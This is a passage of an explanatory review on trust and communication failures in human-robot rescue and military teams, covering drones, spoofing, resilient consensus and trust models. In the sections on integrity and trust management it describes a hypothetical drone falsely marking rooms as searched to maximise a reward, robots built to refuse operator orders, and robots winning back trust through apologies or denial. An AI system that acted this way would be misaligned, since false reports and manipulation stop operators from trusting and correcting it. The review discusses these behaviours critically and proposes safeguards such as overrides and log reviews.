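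CERBERUS let its walking robots explore outside radio range for a set time of 5 to 13 minutes, then gave them about the same time to come back and report. With the longest setting, the operator could go 26 minutes without news. Longer trips also put more findings at risk, because a robot that breaks down before reporting loses everything it found. If a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down in each minute, it returns from a 10-minute trip about 90% of the time and from a 26-minute trip only 77% of the time.

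Tranzatto and colleagues believe that short, frequent trips helped, but nobody ran the same course with longer trips. In a practice run where they kept every robot within radio range, the robots explored less and the team scored 6 points, compared with 7 the day before. The organisers had changed the course overnight, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

MARBLE's wheeled robots carried radio beacons to drop along the way. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team's four robots worked on their own except during their launches and on five occasions when the operator took over. On one, the operator spent ten minutes steering a robot through fog that its software couldn't handle, which led to six more points, a third of the team's total (although a table in the same paper gives two).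 On another, the operator spent 200 seconds trying to walk a robot down some stairs and failed because the link kept dropping.

CSIRO researchers later measured how much the operator contributes, using twelve half-hour missions with two expert operators (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022, *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*). The teams found 90 of 96 objects when the operator could direct the robots, and 81 when the operator could only confirm the robots' finds. The operators mostly set priorities and waypoints and did very little steering. On one course, an obstacle left a gap too narrow for the autonomous robots to pass, and the operator's intervention solved the problem.

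Directing robots also left the operators less time for reports. On average they took 103 seconds to look at a newly detected object, compared with 68 seconds when they weren't allowed to intervene. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) quotes an analysis of the 2021 final that described the human as "often the critical performance limiter". Both findings can be true if operators help most when they intervene rarely. The missions provide little evidence about link loss because the researchers had placed radio nodes around the course beforehand.

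Controlling a robot by cable avoids the problems of radio but creates others. In October 2011, the robot Quince was surveying a reactor building at the Fukushima nuclear plant when its communication cable failed, and its operators had to abandon the robot on the third floor.

### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, people often call any uncrewed machine "autonomous", although most of these machines are remotely controlled. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that many early ground robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, while supply routes now run for 15 to 20 kilometres through the most dangerous zone. One Ukrainian unit used a single robot for 18 trips in a month, which took 88.5 hours in total according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Each trip averaged almost five hours, during which a broken video link can leave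 the robot stuck in a crater.

Crews switch between radio, satellite internet, fibre-optic cable and relay drones. Since mid-2026, Russia has used dedicated systems to jam the frequencies of Starlink, the satellite service that many Ukrainian units rely on. Even without jamming, Starlink often can't carry continuous video from a ground robot. Bidochko notes that each additional machine generally needs another operator.

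Software that takes over for the last stretch of a flight is more advanced. An attack drone's radio link often breaks as the drone descends, so the operator picks a target while the link still works and the software keeps the drone on course. The Washington think tank CSIS estimates in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The report draws on interviews with military officials and manufacturers, who have an interest in high figures, rather than on a controlled trial. The estimate is also clearly rough, because CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but a rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold.

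Longer stretches without an operator are riskier. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. One Ukrainian regiment says its ground robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without intervention (UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*, 2026). Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser, which a rescue team could rarely do.

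Cooperation between machines is the least developed area. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which one operator marks an area on a map and software plans collision-free routes for a group of cargo drones. The drones fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry reports that a battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but it is promoting the system. It calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare and credits their "secure communications", which suggests that they still need a working link.

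The drone software company Swarmer (2026) says its product has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The figure comes from a press release by a company with shares to sell, and it doesn't show how many missions involved several drones working together. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* dates Swarmer's first reported success with a small swarm to September 2025, when one operator controlled a scout and two bombers. The company has since tested groups of up to 25 drones. In May 2026, the director of Ukraine's defence AI centre said that swarms were still in testing, and the head of a rival company called them "completely overrated" (blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones*, 2026).

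### Guiding a group through a bad link

A poor link can also tire the operator. In *Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Fernandez Rojas, Debie and colleagues, 2020), 16 people steered a simulated drone that shepherded four ground vehicles to a destination. The vehicles kept formation on their own, but only the operator knew the destination. Video and position data arrived one or nine seconds late, with few or many video frames lost.

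| Link | Workload (1 to 7) | Heartbeats per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Short delay, few lost frames | 4.4 | 72 |
| Long delay, few lost frames | 4.7 | 74 |
| Short delay, many lost frames | 5.0 | 79 |
| Long delay, many lost frames | 5.9 | 84 |

For both measures, only the difference between the best and worst links was statistically significant. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

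Participants also wore a headset that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Software used 19 features of these signals to identify which of the four links a person had, with about 82% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Fernandez Rojas and colleagues hope that systems could eventually use such signals to detect when an operator needs help. *Using Physiological Information to Classify Task Difficulty in Human-Swarm Interaction* (2021) also found that brain signals could indicate how hard a search mission was for people directing groups of air and ground vehicles.

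The 82% may be too high. The software analysed ten-second samples that overlapped by half, so some of the test data may also have been in the training data. It might also have detected people's reactions to a jerky picture instead of their workload. A system already has data on the delay and lost frames, so it doesn't need a headset to detect a bad link. The title of a study on remotely operated robots, *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment*, suggests the cheaper option of tracking how well the operator does the job.

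A better display may help more than a headset. In Walker and colleagues' swarm experiment, displaying the robots' predicted positions made up for much of the delay. Prediction works less well, however, for a drone that keeps meeting unexpected rubble than for robots crossing an open field.

### False positions

When position data is false, the map no longer matches the site, often without anyone noticing. In 2013, Todd Humphreys's group at the University of Texas sent false GPS signals to a yacht, with the owner's permission. No alarm went off, and the crew saw an ordinary chart on which the yacht seemed to have drifted slightly. They corrected the heading and so steered the yacht off its real course.

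Position estimates can also be wrong without an adversary. MARBLE's robots estimated their positions from laser scans and motion sensors, and 11 of the team's 34 reports failed because the position was more than five metres off. CERBERUS combined its robots' data into a shared map, but a stretch with featureless walls caused false matches between images, which skewed the map. The operator mostly relied on the robots' individual estimates instead.

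A drone's software can catch some false position readings by comparing each new position with how far the drone could have flown since the last one. A drone with a top speed of five metres a second can't have moved 200 metres in ten seconds, so the software should reject that reading. A slow drift is harder to catch. If the drone's motion sensors can be wrong by one metre a second, a false signal that shifts the position by half a metre a second stays within that error and can go undetected. After two minutes, the drone is 60 metres from its position on the map.

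Teammates can also help detect false positions. If two drones measure the distance between them as 20 metres but report positions 80 metres apart, at least one position must be wrong. But a false signal that shifts both reported positions equally leaves the distance between them unchanged. To catch this, the team needs a fixed landmark, such as a corner of the north tower that a camera can recognise. Without one, the drones could still follow walls or keep within sight of a firefighter, but they should no longer rely on the no-go zone to keep them away from the tanks.

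How much an operator should rely on the drones after an alarm depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that false signals affect 10 flights in 1,000, and that a detector raises an alarm on 90% of those flights and on 5% of normal ones. It will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so an alarm is right only about 15% of the time. If an adversary is known to be nearby and half of all flights are affected, an alarm from the same detector is right about 95% of the time.

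An operator who has confirmed one attack should therefore stop relying on satellite positions from any drone in the area, whereas after an ordinary fault it would usually be enough to stop relying on those from the faulty drone. Too much suspicion is also a risk, because an adversary who can set off alarms could stop the search without falsifying any positions.

### Faulty and captured members

A faulty team member may use up the team's attention before it does any other harm. In the Subterranean Challenge final, team CERBERUS had set its gas detectors to trigger at half the official concentration. One robot sent 30 gas reports in five minutes, and the operator had to work through them while directing the other robots. The team scored nothing between minutes 15 and 33. Limiting how many reports of one type a robot can send would have helped.

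Errors can also spread without deception. The Straits Times describes Russian V2U attack drones that have wings of different colours and choose targets in a set order, each watching the one ahead. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may act before its turn and cause those behind it to do the same.

A captured member is more dangerous because its captors can use it to send false information. Encryption keeps outsiders out of the team's communications, but a captured drone already has the keys. If the team agrees on a value by averaging, such as the coordinates of a meeting point, the captured drone can shift the result arbitrarily far (*Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*, 2022).

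Resilient consensus is a way of reaching agreement despite bad members. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) describes the standard rule, W-MSR. The designer first assumes a maximum number of bad members, F. Each member then takes the values it hears, discards the F highest above its own and the F lowest below its own, and averages the rest with its own value. If there are fewer than F values on one side, it discards all the values on that side.

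Suppose a drone estimates that a leak is 5 metres above the ground and receives estimates of 4, 5, 6 and 100 from its neighbours. The plain average, including its own value, is 120/5 = 24. With F = 1, the drone discards the highest and lowest values, 100 and 4, and the remaining 5, 5 and 6 average about 5.3. The drone doesn't need to identify which neighbour is lying, but F must be large enough. If two neighbours send 100 and the others send 4 and 5, discarding the highest and lowest values leaves 5, 5 and 100, which average about 36.7.

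The rule also needs a well-connected network. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives the conditions:

- If each normal member has at most F bad neighbours, a (2F + 1)-robust network is enough. For F = 1, this takes at least five members, even if all of them can hear one another.
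- If the whole team has at most F bad members, and each sends the same value to everyone, the network must be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. For any two separate groups, either every member of one group has F + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least F + 1 members across both groups do.

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) shows that machines can fail to agree even when the network has many links. Suppose the sixteen machines form two groups of eight, and each machine receives values from its whole group and from one partner in the other group. At least eight machines would have to fail before the network split. But if one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, each machine receives only one value from the other group and discards it as extreme. The groups therefore never agree, even though no machine sends false values.

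Checking robustness gets very hard as teams grow. A computer can handle the 43 million or so ways to sort sixteen machines into two groups and a remainder, but the number triples with each extra machine, and the links change as the machines move. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, show that a sparser network is enough if members pass on each other's values. In *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024), the robots move so that the network stays robust, which may keep them closer together than is ideal for a search.

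The rule makes it harder to steer a group through a leader. When a leader heads east at 90 degrees and its two followers head north at 0, a follower with F = 1 discards the leader's heading as extreme and never turns. The 2024 paper guarantees that followers reach the leaders' value if the network is "strongly" (2F + 1)-robust. When F = 1, this requires at least three leaders, and the operator would have to give all three the same order.

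The rule also discards outliers from drones that are working properly. If only one drone can see through a gap in the smoke, the rule will discard its estimate, even though it may be the best one. Resilient consensus therefore suits quantities that every drone can estimate about equally well, while a casualty report should go to a person or trigger a closer look. The method also fails if false GPS signals affect every drone at once, because the number of bad members then far exceeds F and the operator sees the whole team agree on the wrong position.

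### Destroyed members

When a machine is destroyed, its current job stops, and so do any messages it was relaying. Others can take over if the team has spares. If each robot has an independent chance p of getting through, the chance that at least one of n robots does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each robot has a 30% chance of success (p = 0.3), seven attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him back alive. The formula is too optimistic if all the robots take the same road, because whatever destroyed the first is probably still there.

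The head of Tencore, which makes ground robots, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five of them a day. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 4,073 Russian ground robots destroyed or disabled between January and 23 November 2026 (Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів*, 2026). The ministry checks each case on video, but the figure is one side's count of the other's losses.

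Ukrainian units keep using ground robots despite such losses because the alternative is to send people. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that the ministry recorded 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, more than four times the January figure. Units earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission they log, so they have a reason to log as many as possible, and the total doesn't show how many attempts failed. One brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations, but UA.News puts robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%.

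Many losses involve no enemy. MARBLE lost two of its four robots in the final when one had a hardware failure and another slipped on a rock and fell. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which human operators contributed to more than half of robot failures.

Operators can sometimes save a machine by abandoning its task early. In February 2017, the company that runs the Fukushima plant sent a robot to clear debris inside a reactor's containment vessel. After about two hours, radiation had darkened the camera picture, so the crew pulled the robot out while they could still see.

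On the damaged site, the operator might see only that part of the map stays blank. If three drones have disappeared in the same corridor, software that sends the nearest free drone to the nearest unexplored area will send a fourth. A better rule would be to mark the corridor as dangerous after the second loss and ask a person before sending anything else.

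## Defining, measuring and modelling trust

Researchers distinguish trust, a person's attitude towards a machine, from reliance, the person's use of it. The two can differ. For example, an operator who has lost three drones in one corridor will probably trust a fourth less, but might still send it in if someone there is calling for help.

Suppose a firefighter is lost in thick smoke, with a dead radio and little air left. A ground robot rolls past with a lit arrow pointing left. The firefighter saw the same robot drive into a wall an hour ago and thinks it is probably lost too, but follows it for lack of a better idea.

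The firefighter relies on the robot by following it, since reliance is the observable act of leaving something to another member. The firefighter also complies by turning left at the arrow, since compliance means acting on a particular prompt or recommendation. Yet the firefighter hardly trusts the robot and would abandon it for almost any alternative. Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, and here it depends on whether the robot can find the exit. If the robot's map is good, the firefighter is wrong to distrust it, but the mistake does no harm until they pass another staircase and the firefighter has a choice.

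### Calibrated trust

In the standard account, a 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their framework, which the National Academies summarise, reliance depends not only on trust but also on self-confidence, workload and the demands of the task, so a firefighter can rely on a robot they distrust.

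Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) describes misuse, in which people trust a machine too much and use it for tasks they would do better themselves, and disuse, in which they trust it too little and do by hand what it would do better.

An operator's trust in a machine can be right on average but wrong in particular conditions. Suppose a drone finds 90% of casualties in clear air and 50% in smoke, and half the rooms are smoky. An operator who always expects it to find 70% has the correct average, but will rely on the drone too much in smoke and too little in clear air.

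Even well-calibrated trust may not improve a team's results. The National Academies cite several studies in which it didn't, and one explanation is that the person and the machine often fail in the same situations. If neither the drone nor the firefighter can search in smoke, knowing that the drone will fail doesn't help much. It can also make sense to rely on a drone that searches worse than a firefighter, if this frees the firefighter to treat a casualty.

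### Can a machine have integrity?

Webb and Hunt use a more recent model by Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh, which splits trust into capability, predictability and integrity. Two drones that each find eight in ten casualties are equally capable. If one misses people at random and the other misses only those under rubble, the second is more predictable, so the operator can send someone to check the rubble. Integrity is the moral part. A drone that skipped a room would show integrity by reporting the omission instead of marking the room as searched.

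Abbass and colleagues doubt that present machines can be trusted in this sense. They argue that trust requires free will and that both parties must understand what trust is. Otherwise, a person only has confidence in the machine's performance. They write that when a machine fails, people regard its manufacturer as untrustworthy, not the machine. By this reasoning, if a drone marks a skipped room as searched, the drone has a defect and any lack of integrity is its manufacturer's.

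The same paper describes an older model by Roger Mayer and colleagues, in which integrity is the degree to which someone's actions match the values of the person trusting them. A machine could meet that definition without free will, and engineers could test for it by checking whether a drone's reports are as accurate when nobody seems to be watching. The definition may be too broad, since a lock that never opens for the wrong key could also meet it, and we wouldn't call a lock honest. But integrity is worth assessing separately once a machine can sacrifice accuracy for another aim. For example, a drone that has learned to maximise the number of rooms it marks as searched could be capable and predictable but still mark rooms it hasn't searched.

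Webb and Hunt want robots to track whether their teammates break regulations, but leave people responsible for keeping the team's goals in line with human values. This division seems sensible, because a machine's behaviour can have integrity in a limited sense but only people can be held accountable for the result.

### Questionnaires and ratings

Most studies measure trust by asking people about it, often with Kristin Schaefer's 14-item Trust Perception Scale. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) used this scale and one for industrial robots, and found high internal consistency (0.89 and 0.95 out of 1). Answers to different items agreed with each other, but this doesn't guarantee that they measured trust. The paper also warns that questionnaires completed after a task may miss changes in trust during it.

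People also interpret the items differently, and some give the answers they think are expected, which Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022) call social desirability in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*. Different scales may not measure the same thing. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, concluded that two trust scales captured distinct constructs. The National Academies also suggest measuring distrust separately, since it may not simply be the absence of trust.

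Mixed teams add another difficulty because researchers developed most scales for either human colleagues or automation. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) addresses the concern that such scales may miss what is specific to mixed teams. A scale is sensitive if its scores change when trust changes. One with questions only about reliability might miss a loss of trust after a drone stops warning its teammates about hazards. A corrigendum to the study (2025) appeared in the same proceedings volume, so anyone using the study to choose a scale should check both.

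Continuous ratings capture changes that a final questionnaire misses. In some experiments, participants move a slider after every ten-second task. But each rating interrupts the work, and being asked about trust a hundred times may affect how people think about it. Webb and Hunt leave pop-up surveys out of their plans for real missions because such surveys would be unwelcome in a dangerous situation.

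### Choices and gaze

Researchers can also record when people hand over a task or take it back. This doesn't interrupt anyone, but it may be a poor measure of trust. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators managed four simulated tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used it.

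Task type and workload mattered more. Aviators chose to delegate resource management in 59 of 68 cases but communications in only 25. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation under high workload. With 17 people and five-minute trials, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. In a search-and-rescue experiment described by Beth Hartzler, behaviour that indicated high trust was more common when people reported high trust. So choices may reflect trust in some settings, but they can't show why someone made them. For example, a log of the firefighter in the smoke would show perfect reliance and compliance, but not the reason for either.

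Gaze may also indicate trust. Webb and Hunt cite a study in which people fixated on things more after a robot had violated their trust, apparently because they were reassessing it. But a person might also stare at a drone because it is interesting or on course to hit them, and eye trackers are hard to fit under a breathing mask. Heart rate and sweating can also change for reasons other than trust. Ranes and colleagues left them out of their analysis because they reflect stress more directly than trust.

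### Moving in step with a robot

People who work well together often synchronise their movements. *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trust in a robot could be detected from movement. Each of 22 participants searched a space of about 200 square metres for damage to imaginary gas pipes, with help from two rovers. Participants scanned some codes alone and had to call a rover for others. Two experimenters secretly drove the rovers. For half the participants, the rovers stopped responding for three minutes.

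Average trust after the task was significantly lower in the group with the outage (60.5%) than in the other group (81.1%). Within the outage group, trust fell from 73.3% to 60.5%, but this drop was not significant. One participant said they would return only to "half trust", because they now knew the robot could cut out.

Beacons on the rovers and on the participant's hard hat tracked their movements. Whenever a rover was within two metres, the researchers compared its speed over time with the participant's using cross-approximate entropy, which is higher when the two patterns are less similar. In the outage group, people whose movements became less synchronised with the blue rover tended to lose more trust (a correlation of −0.65). The correlation for the red rover was −0.42 and not significant, and the group without an outage showed no significant correlations.

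This is weak evidence. Each correlation is based on about ten people, because some tracking data was lost. The researchers tested four correlations, and four independent tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result even if there are no real effects. Webb and colleagues point out that people may have found it hard to get back into a rhythm after three minutes, or may have lost trust in the communications link rather than the rovers. Movement also can't be used to measure the trust of an operator who sits in a van.

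Combining measures of trust would help, since they fail in different ways. Only 23.5% of the papers reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) combined them.

### Trust as a Beta distribution

If trust is hard to measure during a mission, software might predict it from the machine's record. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two values, α and β. The predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

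trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. Suppose α and β both start at 2, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3:

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Eight successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| One failure | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Fifteen more successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Another failure | 25 | 8 | 0.76 |

It takes fifteen successes to undo one failure. The second failure lowers trust by only half as much as the first, because the person has more experience to weigh it against. A failure also lowers trust more when trust is high. Someone with α = 2 and β = 10 has a trust of 0.17 and would lose only 0.03. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found a similar pattern in people watching a robot clear a table.

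If a machine succeeds with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

r w_s / (r w_s + (1 − r) w_f)

For a drone that succeeds 90% of the time, these weights give a trust level of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. The person's trust therefore stays below the drone's success rate however long they work together. This may be reasonable if a failure does more harm than a success does good.

The weights in this example are illustrative. Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who each did 100 tasks with four simulated drones and rated their trust after every task. For most people, failures had the larger weight. The model learned from each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had modified them to use only the drones' performance, so one of them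 lacked information on people's behaviour that it normally uses.

### How people differ

Some people's trust hardly follows the model. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, gave 130 people a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. Ninety-one were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed roughly as the model predicts. Another 25 were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low, and 14 were "oscillators", whose trust swung widely. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) had found the same three types in a different kind of task.

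On average, failures had a weight of 2.57 and successes 1.64. The disbelievers account for this difference, with weights of 6.48 for failures and 0.43 for successes. In the Bayesian group, successes had slightly more weight (2.21) than failures (1.88).

Failures could still affect the Bayesian group more than successes. Its average starting values were about 232 for α and 128 for β, which gives a trust of 0.64. One failure then lowers trust by about 0.0033 and one success raises it by about 0.0022, because trust above 0.5 is further from 0 than from 1. Both changes are much smaller than the 0.17 drop in the illustrative example, so a single ordinary error by a detector probably matters much less than that example suggests.

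The disbelievers checked the detector's advice themselves 78% of the time, compared with 51% for the Bayesian group, but were not significantly better at detecting threats. They also scored lower on the other task, which they had to neglect while checking.

Chung and Yang also tried to predict people's types from traits such as neuroticism and expectations of automation. Their method was right 70% of the time, the same as labelling everyone "Bayesian", because 91 of the 130 people were that type. Unlike that shortcut, it identified some of the disbelievers and oscillators.

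Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the machine's ability is constant, each task either succeeds or fails, and the operator learns the result immediately. The last assumption is often false on a damaged site. If a drone reports that a room is empty but has missed a casualty inside, the operator will count the report as a success, and their trust will rise until someone finds the casualty.

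### Letting trust set the autonomy

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, estimate trust from the log of messages between a person and remote robots. They assume that each type of message occurs at a rate of

λ₀ exp(θ₁S₁ + θ₂S₂ + …)

The S terms describe the circumstances, such as who is sending the message, how often the pair has exchanged similar ones, and how much the person trusts the robot. The θ terms set how much each of these matters, and λ₀ is a base rate. The software learns the θ terms from a practice session, after which the person rates their trust in each robot. During a mission, it infers the most likely level of trust from the messages.

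Suppose an operator asks a robot "What are you doing?" three times a minute when trust is low and once a minute when it is high. The software initially treats low and high trust as equally likely, then receives five questions in two minutes. If questions arrive at random around these rates, the probability of low trust rises to about 82%. However, the operator might be asking because the fire has spread. The opposite error is more worrying in a hostile environment, because a jammed link also produces few questions, and software that ignores jamming could mistake the silence for high trust.

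Li and Zhang define a robot's autonomy level as the probability that it sticks to its own plan when an order contradicts its reasoning. At a level of 0.9, it would refuse nine out of ten such orders. While trust is stable, the software sets the autonomy level to match it. When trust is new or has just dropped, the robot also tries to build trust, for example by explaining its decision and asking for confirmation.

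Sixteen students tested the system in a simulated earthquake rescue with two robots. One building had a gas leak that only the robots could detect and that would eventually cause an explosion. With the adaptive system, the students prevented the explosion in almost 100% of trials, significantly more often than when the robots' autonomy was fixed to match the trust the students had reported after practice. They also sent fewer commands, although they didn't finish significantly faster. All 16 preferred the adaptive system, but two said people should still be able to override the robots.

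The task favoured robots that disobey, because only the robots had the crucial information. The adaptive robots also gave explanations as part of their strategy, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from estimating trust. A fairer test would have the robots with fixed autonomy give the same explanations, and would include some missions where the human is right and the robot is wrong.

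### Satisficing trust

Li and Zhang's robots act to preserve trust. Webb and Hunt argue that a team only needs enough trust for its task, and call this "satisficing" trust, after Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough. A team with too little trust for a task can either raise trust or lower the amount the task requires.

Suppose an operator's trust in a ground robot has just fallen to 0.67, as in the table. Mapping an empty storeroom might require trust of only 0.5, so the robot can still do that. Leading a casualty across a cracked floor might require 0.8. In the illustrative model, the robot would need ten more successes to reach 0.8, which could take an hour. It would be quicker to lower the requirement by having the operator steer the robot or a firefighter test the floor first. If the radio is down, the operator can't steer, so the team needs the firefighter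 or another route.

To notice such gaps, each robot would continually estimate how much its teammates trust it, based on signs such as frequent overrides or people keeping their distance. It would also estimate how far it can trust its teammates.

The idea is useful because it gives teams an alternative to persuading people to trust the robot. But nobody has shown how to measure the trust that a task requires, let alone on the same scale as a person's trust. The rule also sets only a minimum, so someone who completely trusts a faulty robot would meet it. Webb and Hunt therefore include "trust dampening", such as a warning that a task may be too hard for the robot. Before proceeding, a team should check both that people trust the robot enough and that their trust is justified.

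### When managing trust becomes manipulation

A system that monitors its users' trust and acts to restore it could end up manipulating them. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) examines how a robot's facial and audio expressions affect people's trust in it and trust repair. If a sad face and an apology won back trust after a failure, the robot would be no more capable than before. Li and Zhang's list of repair strategies includes denial, in which the robot admits an error occurred but says it was not at fault.

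A robot can influence an operator's trust without being manipulative. A drone that truthfully explains that dust blocked its camera gives the operator a reason to trust it again in clean air, while one that only displays a sad face does not. Designers could therefore limit robots to giving accurate information about what they can do, what went wrong and how confident they are.

The software's target also determines whether a rise in trust is an improvement. Suppose a robot succeeds half the time and an apology raises trust in it from 0.57 to 0.66. This is an improvement if the software is designed to maximise trust, but a mistake if it is designed to bring trust close to the robot's success rate, because the gap has grown from 0.07 to 0.16.

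Some of Webb and Hunt's other proposals could also serve as safeguards. If a team agrees before a mission on when a robot's autonomy may change, the robot can't gain more by persuading its users. Webb and Hunt also propose reviewing logs after each mission to examine whether the attempts to manage trust were the best available. Reviewers could check whether any attempt led someone to rely on a failing robot. Users should also have the override that two of Li and Zhang's participants asked for.

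A fire service could test for manipulation before it buys such a system. During a training exercise, it could secretly make one drone less reliable and see whether the operators' trust in it falls. If their trust stays high because the drone's apologies are persuasive, the fire service should have the apologies removed.

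## When people come to trust an autonomous teammate

In most experiments, people trust a machine more when it works better, but performance doesn't fully explain their trust. Fighter pilots came to trust a rescue system that most of them had never experienced, and people in a smoke-filled building followed a robot that had lost its way a few minutes earlier.

### Pooled results

A meta-analysis puts the results of separate studies on a common scale and averages them. Kristin Schaefer, who developed the 14-item trust scale, led one of the best known, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016). It used 164 effects from 30 studies that compared groups or conditions, and 63 correlations from another 16 studies.

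| What the studies examined | Average difference in trust (standard deviations) | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| The automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The person | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| All factors | 0.48 | 0.34 |

If trust scores have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations is about 11 points. Someone who used the better automation would report more trust than someone who used the worse automation about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the quality of the automation made no difference.

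In the correlation column, differences between machines account for about 17% of the variation in trust and differences between people for only 3%, but in the group-comparison column the two have almost equal effects. This may be because experimenters can change some things about people, such as their training, while correlations mostly reflect fixed traits.

Schaefer and her colleagues found too few studies to calculate separate effects for the environment, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in how smoke, jamming or danger affects trust. In 2011, Peter Hancock and colleagues had published a smaller meta-analysis of trust in robots, which found that the environment played a moderate role and the robot's performance and attributes played the largest.

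Newer work only partly fills the gap. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles, found that the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. Reliability mattered, but so did some features unrelated to how well an AI performs. In 2025, Wen Duan and colleagues reviewed research on AI teammates and again found the strongest effects for properties of the AI, such as reliability and transparency (how much people can see of what it is doing and why). They described the human, the team and the environment as under-explored.

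McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), sorted experiments into four categories by what people had at stake. Participants relied on a robot of uncertain competence, gave it private information, risked money in a game with it, or worked close to a large, heavy one. Experiments on competence were the most likely to raise trust, so McKenna and colleagues advise designers to improve performance. However, the differences between the four categories were not significant, so the analysis doesn't establish that competence matters more than the rest. An effect was also easier to detect for competence because it had eight studies, while the other categories had four or five each.

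A robot's manner can greatly affect how much people trust it. In *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration*, 29 people solved puzzles with a small talking robot. One version mostly answered questions, while the other also encouraged people and offered help unasked. The researchers excluded five sessions in which the robot could hardly understand the person. In the remaining sessions, trust on one scale averaged 39 out of 100 for the plain version and 67 for the encouraging one. Participants' answers were not significantly more accurate with the encouraging version.

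Some of that extra trust may have been deserved, because the encouraging robot gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges and the plain one in 68%. When the researchers put the five failed sessions back in, the estimated advantage fell by about half and could have been zero. A firefighter shouting through a breathing mask would probably benefit little from a robot's encouraging manner.

### The system that takes over from F-16 pilots

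The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), the F-16 rescue system that Lawless cites. Pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground if they become disoriented or black out in a tight turn. When a crash is imminent, Auto-GCAS takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that engineers designed the system so that it would have prevented up to 98% of past crashes of this kind.

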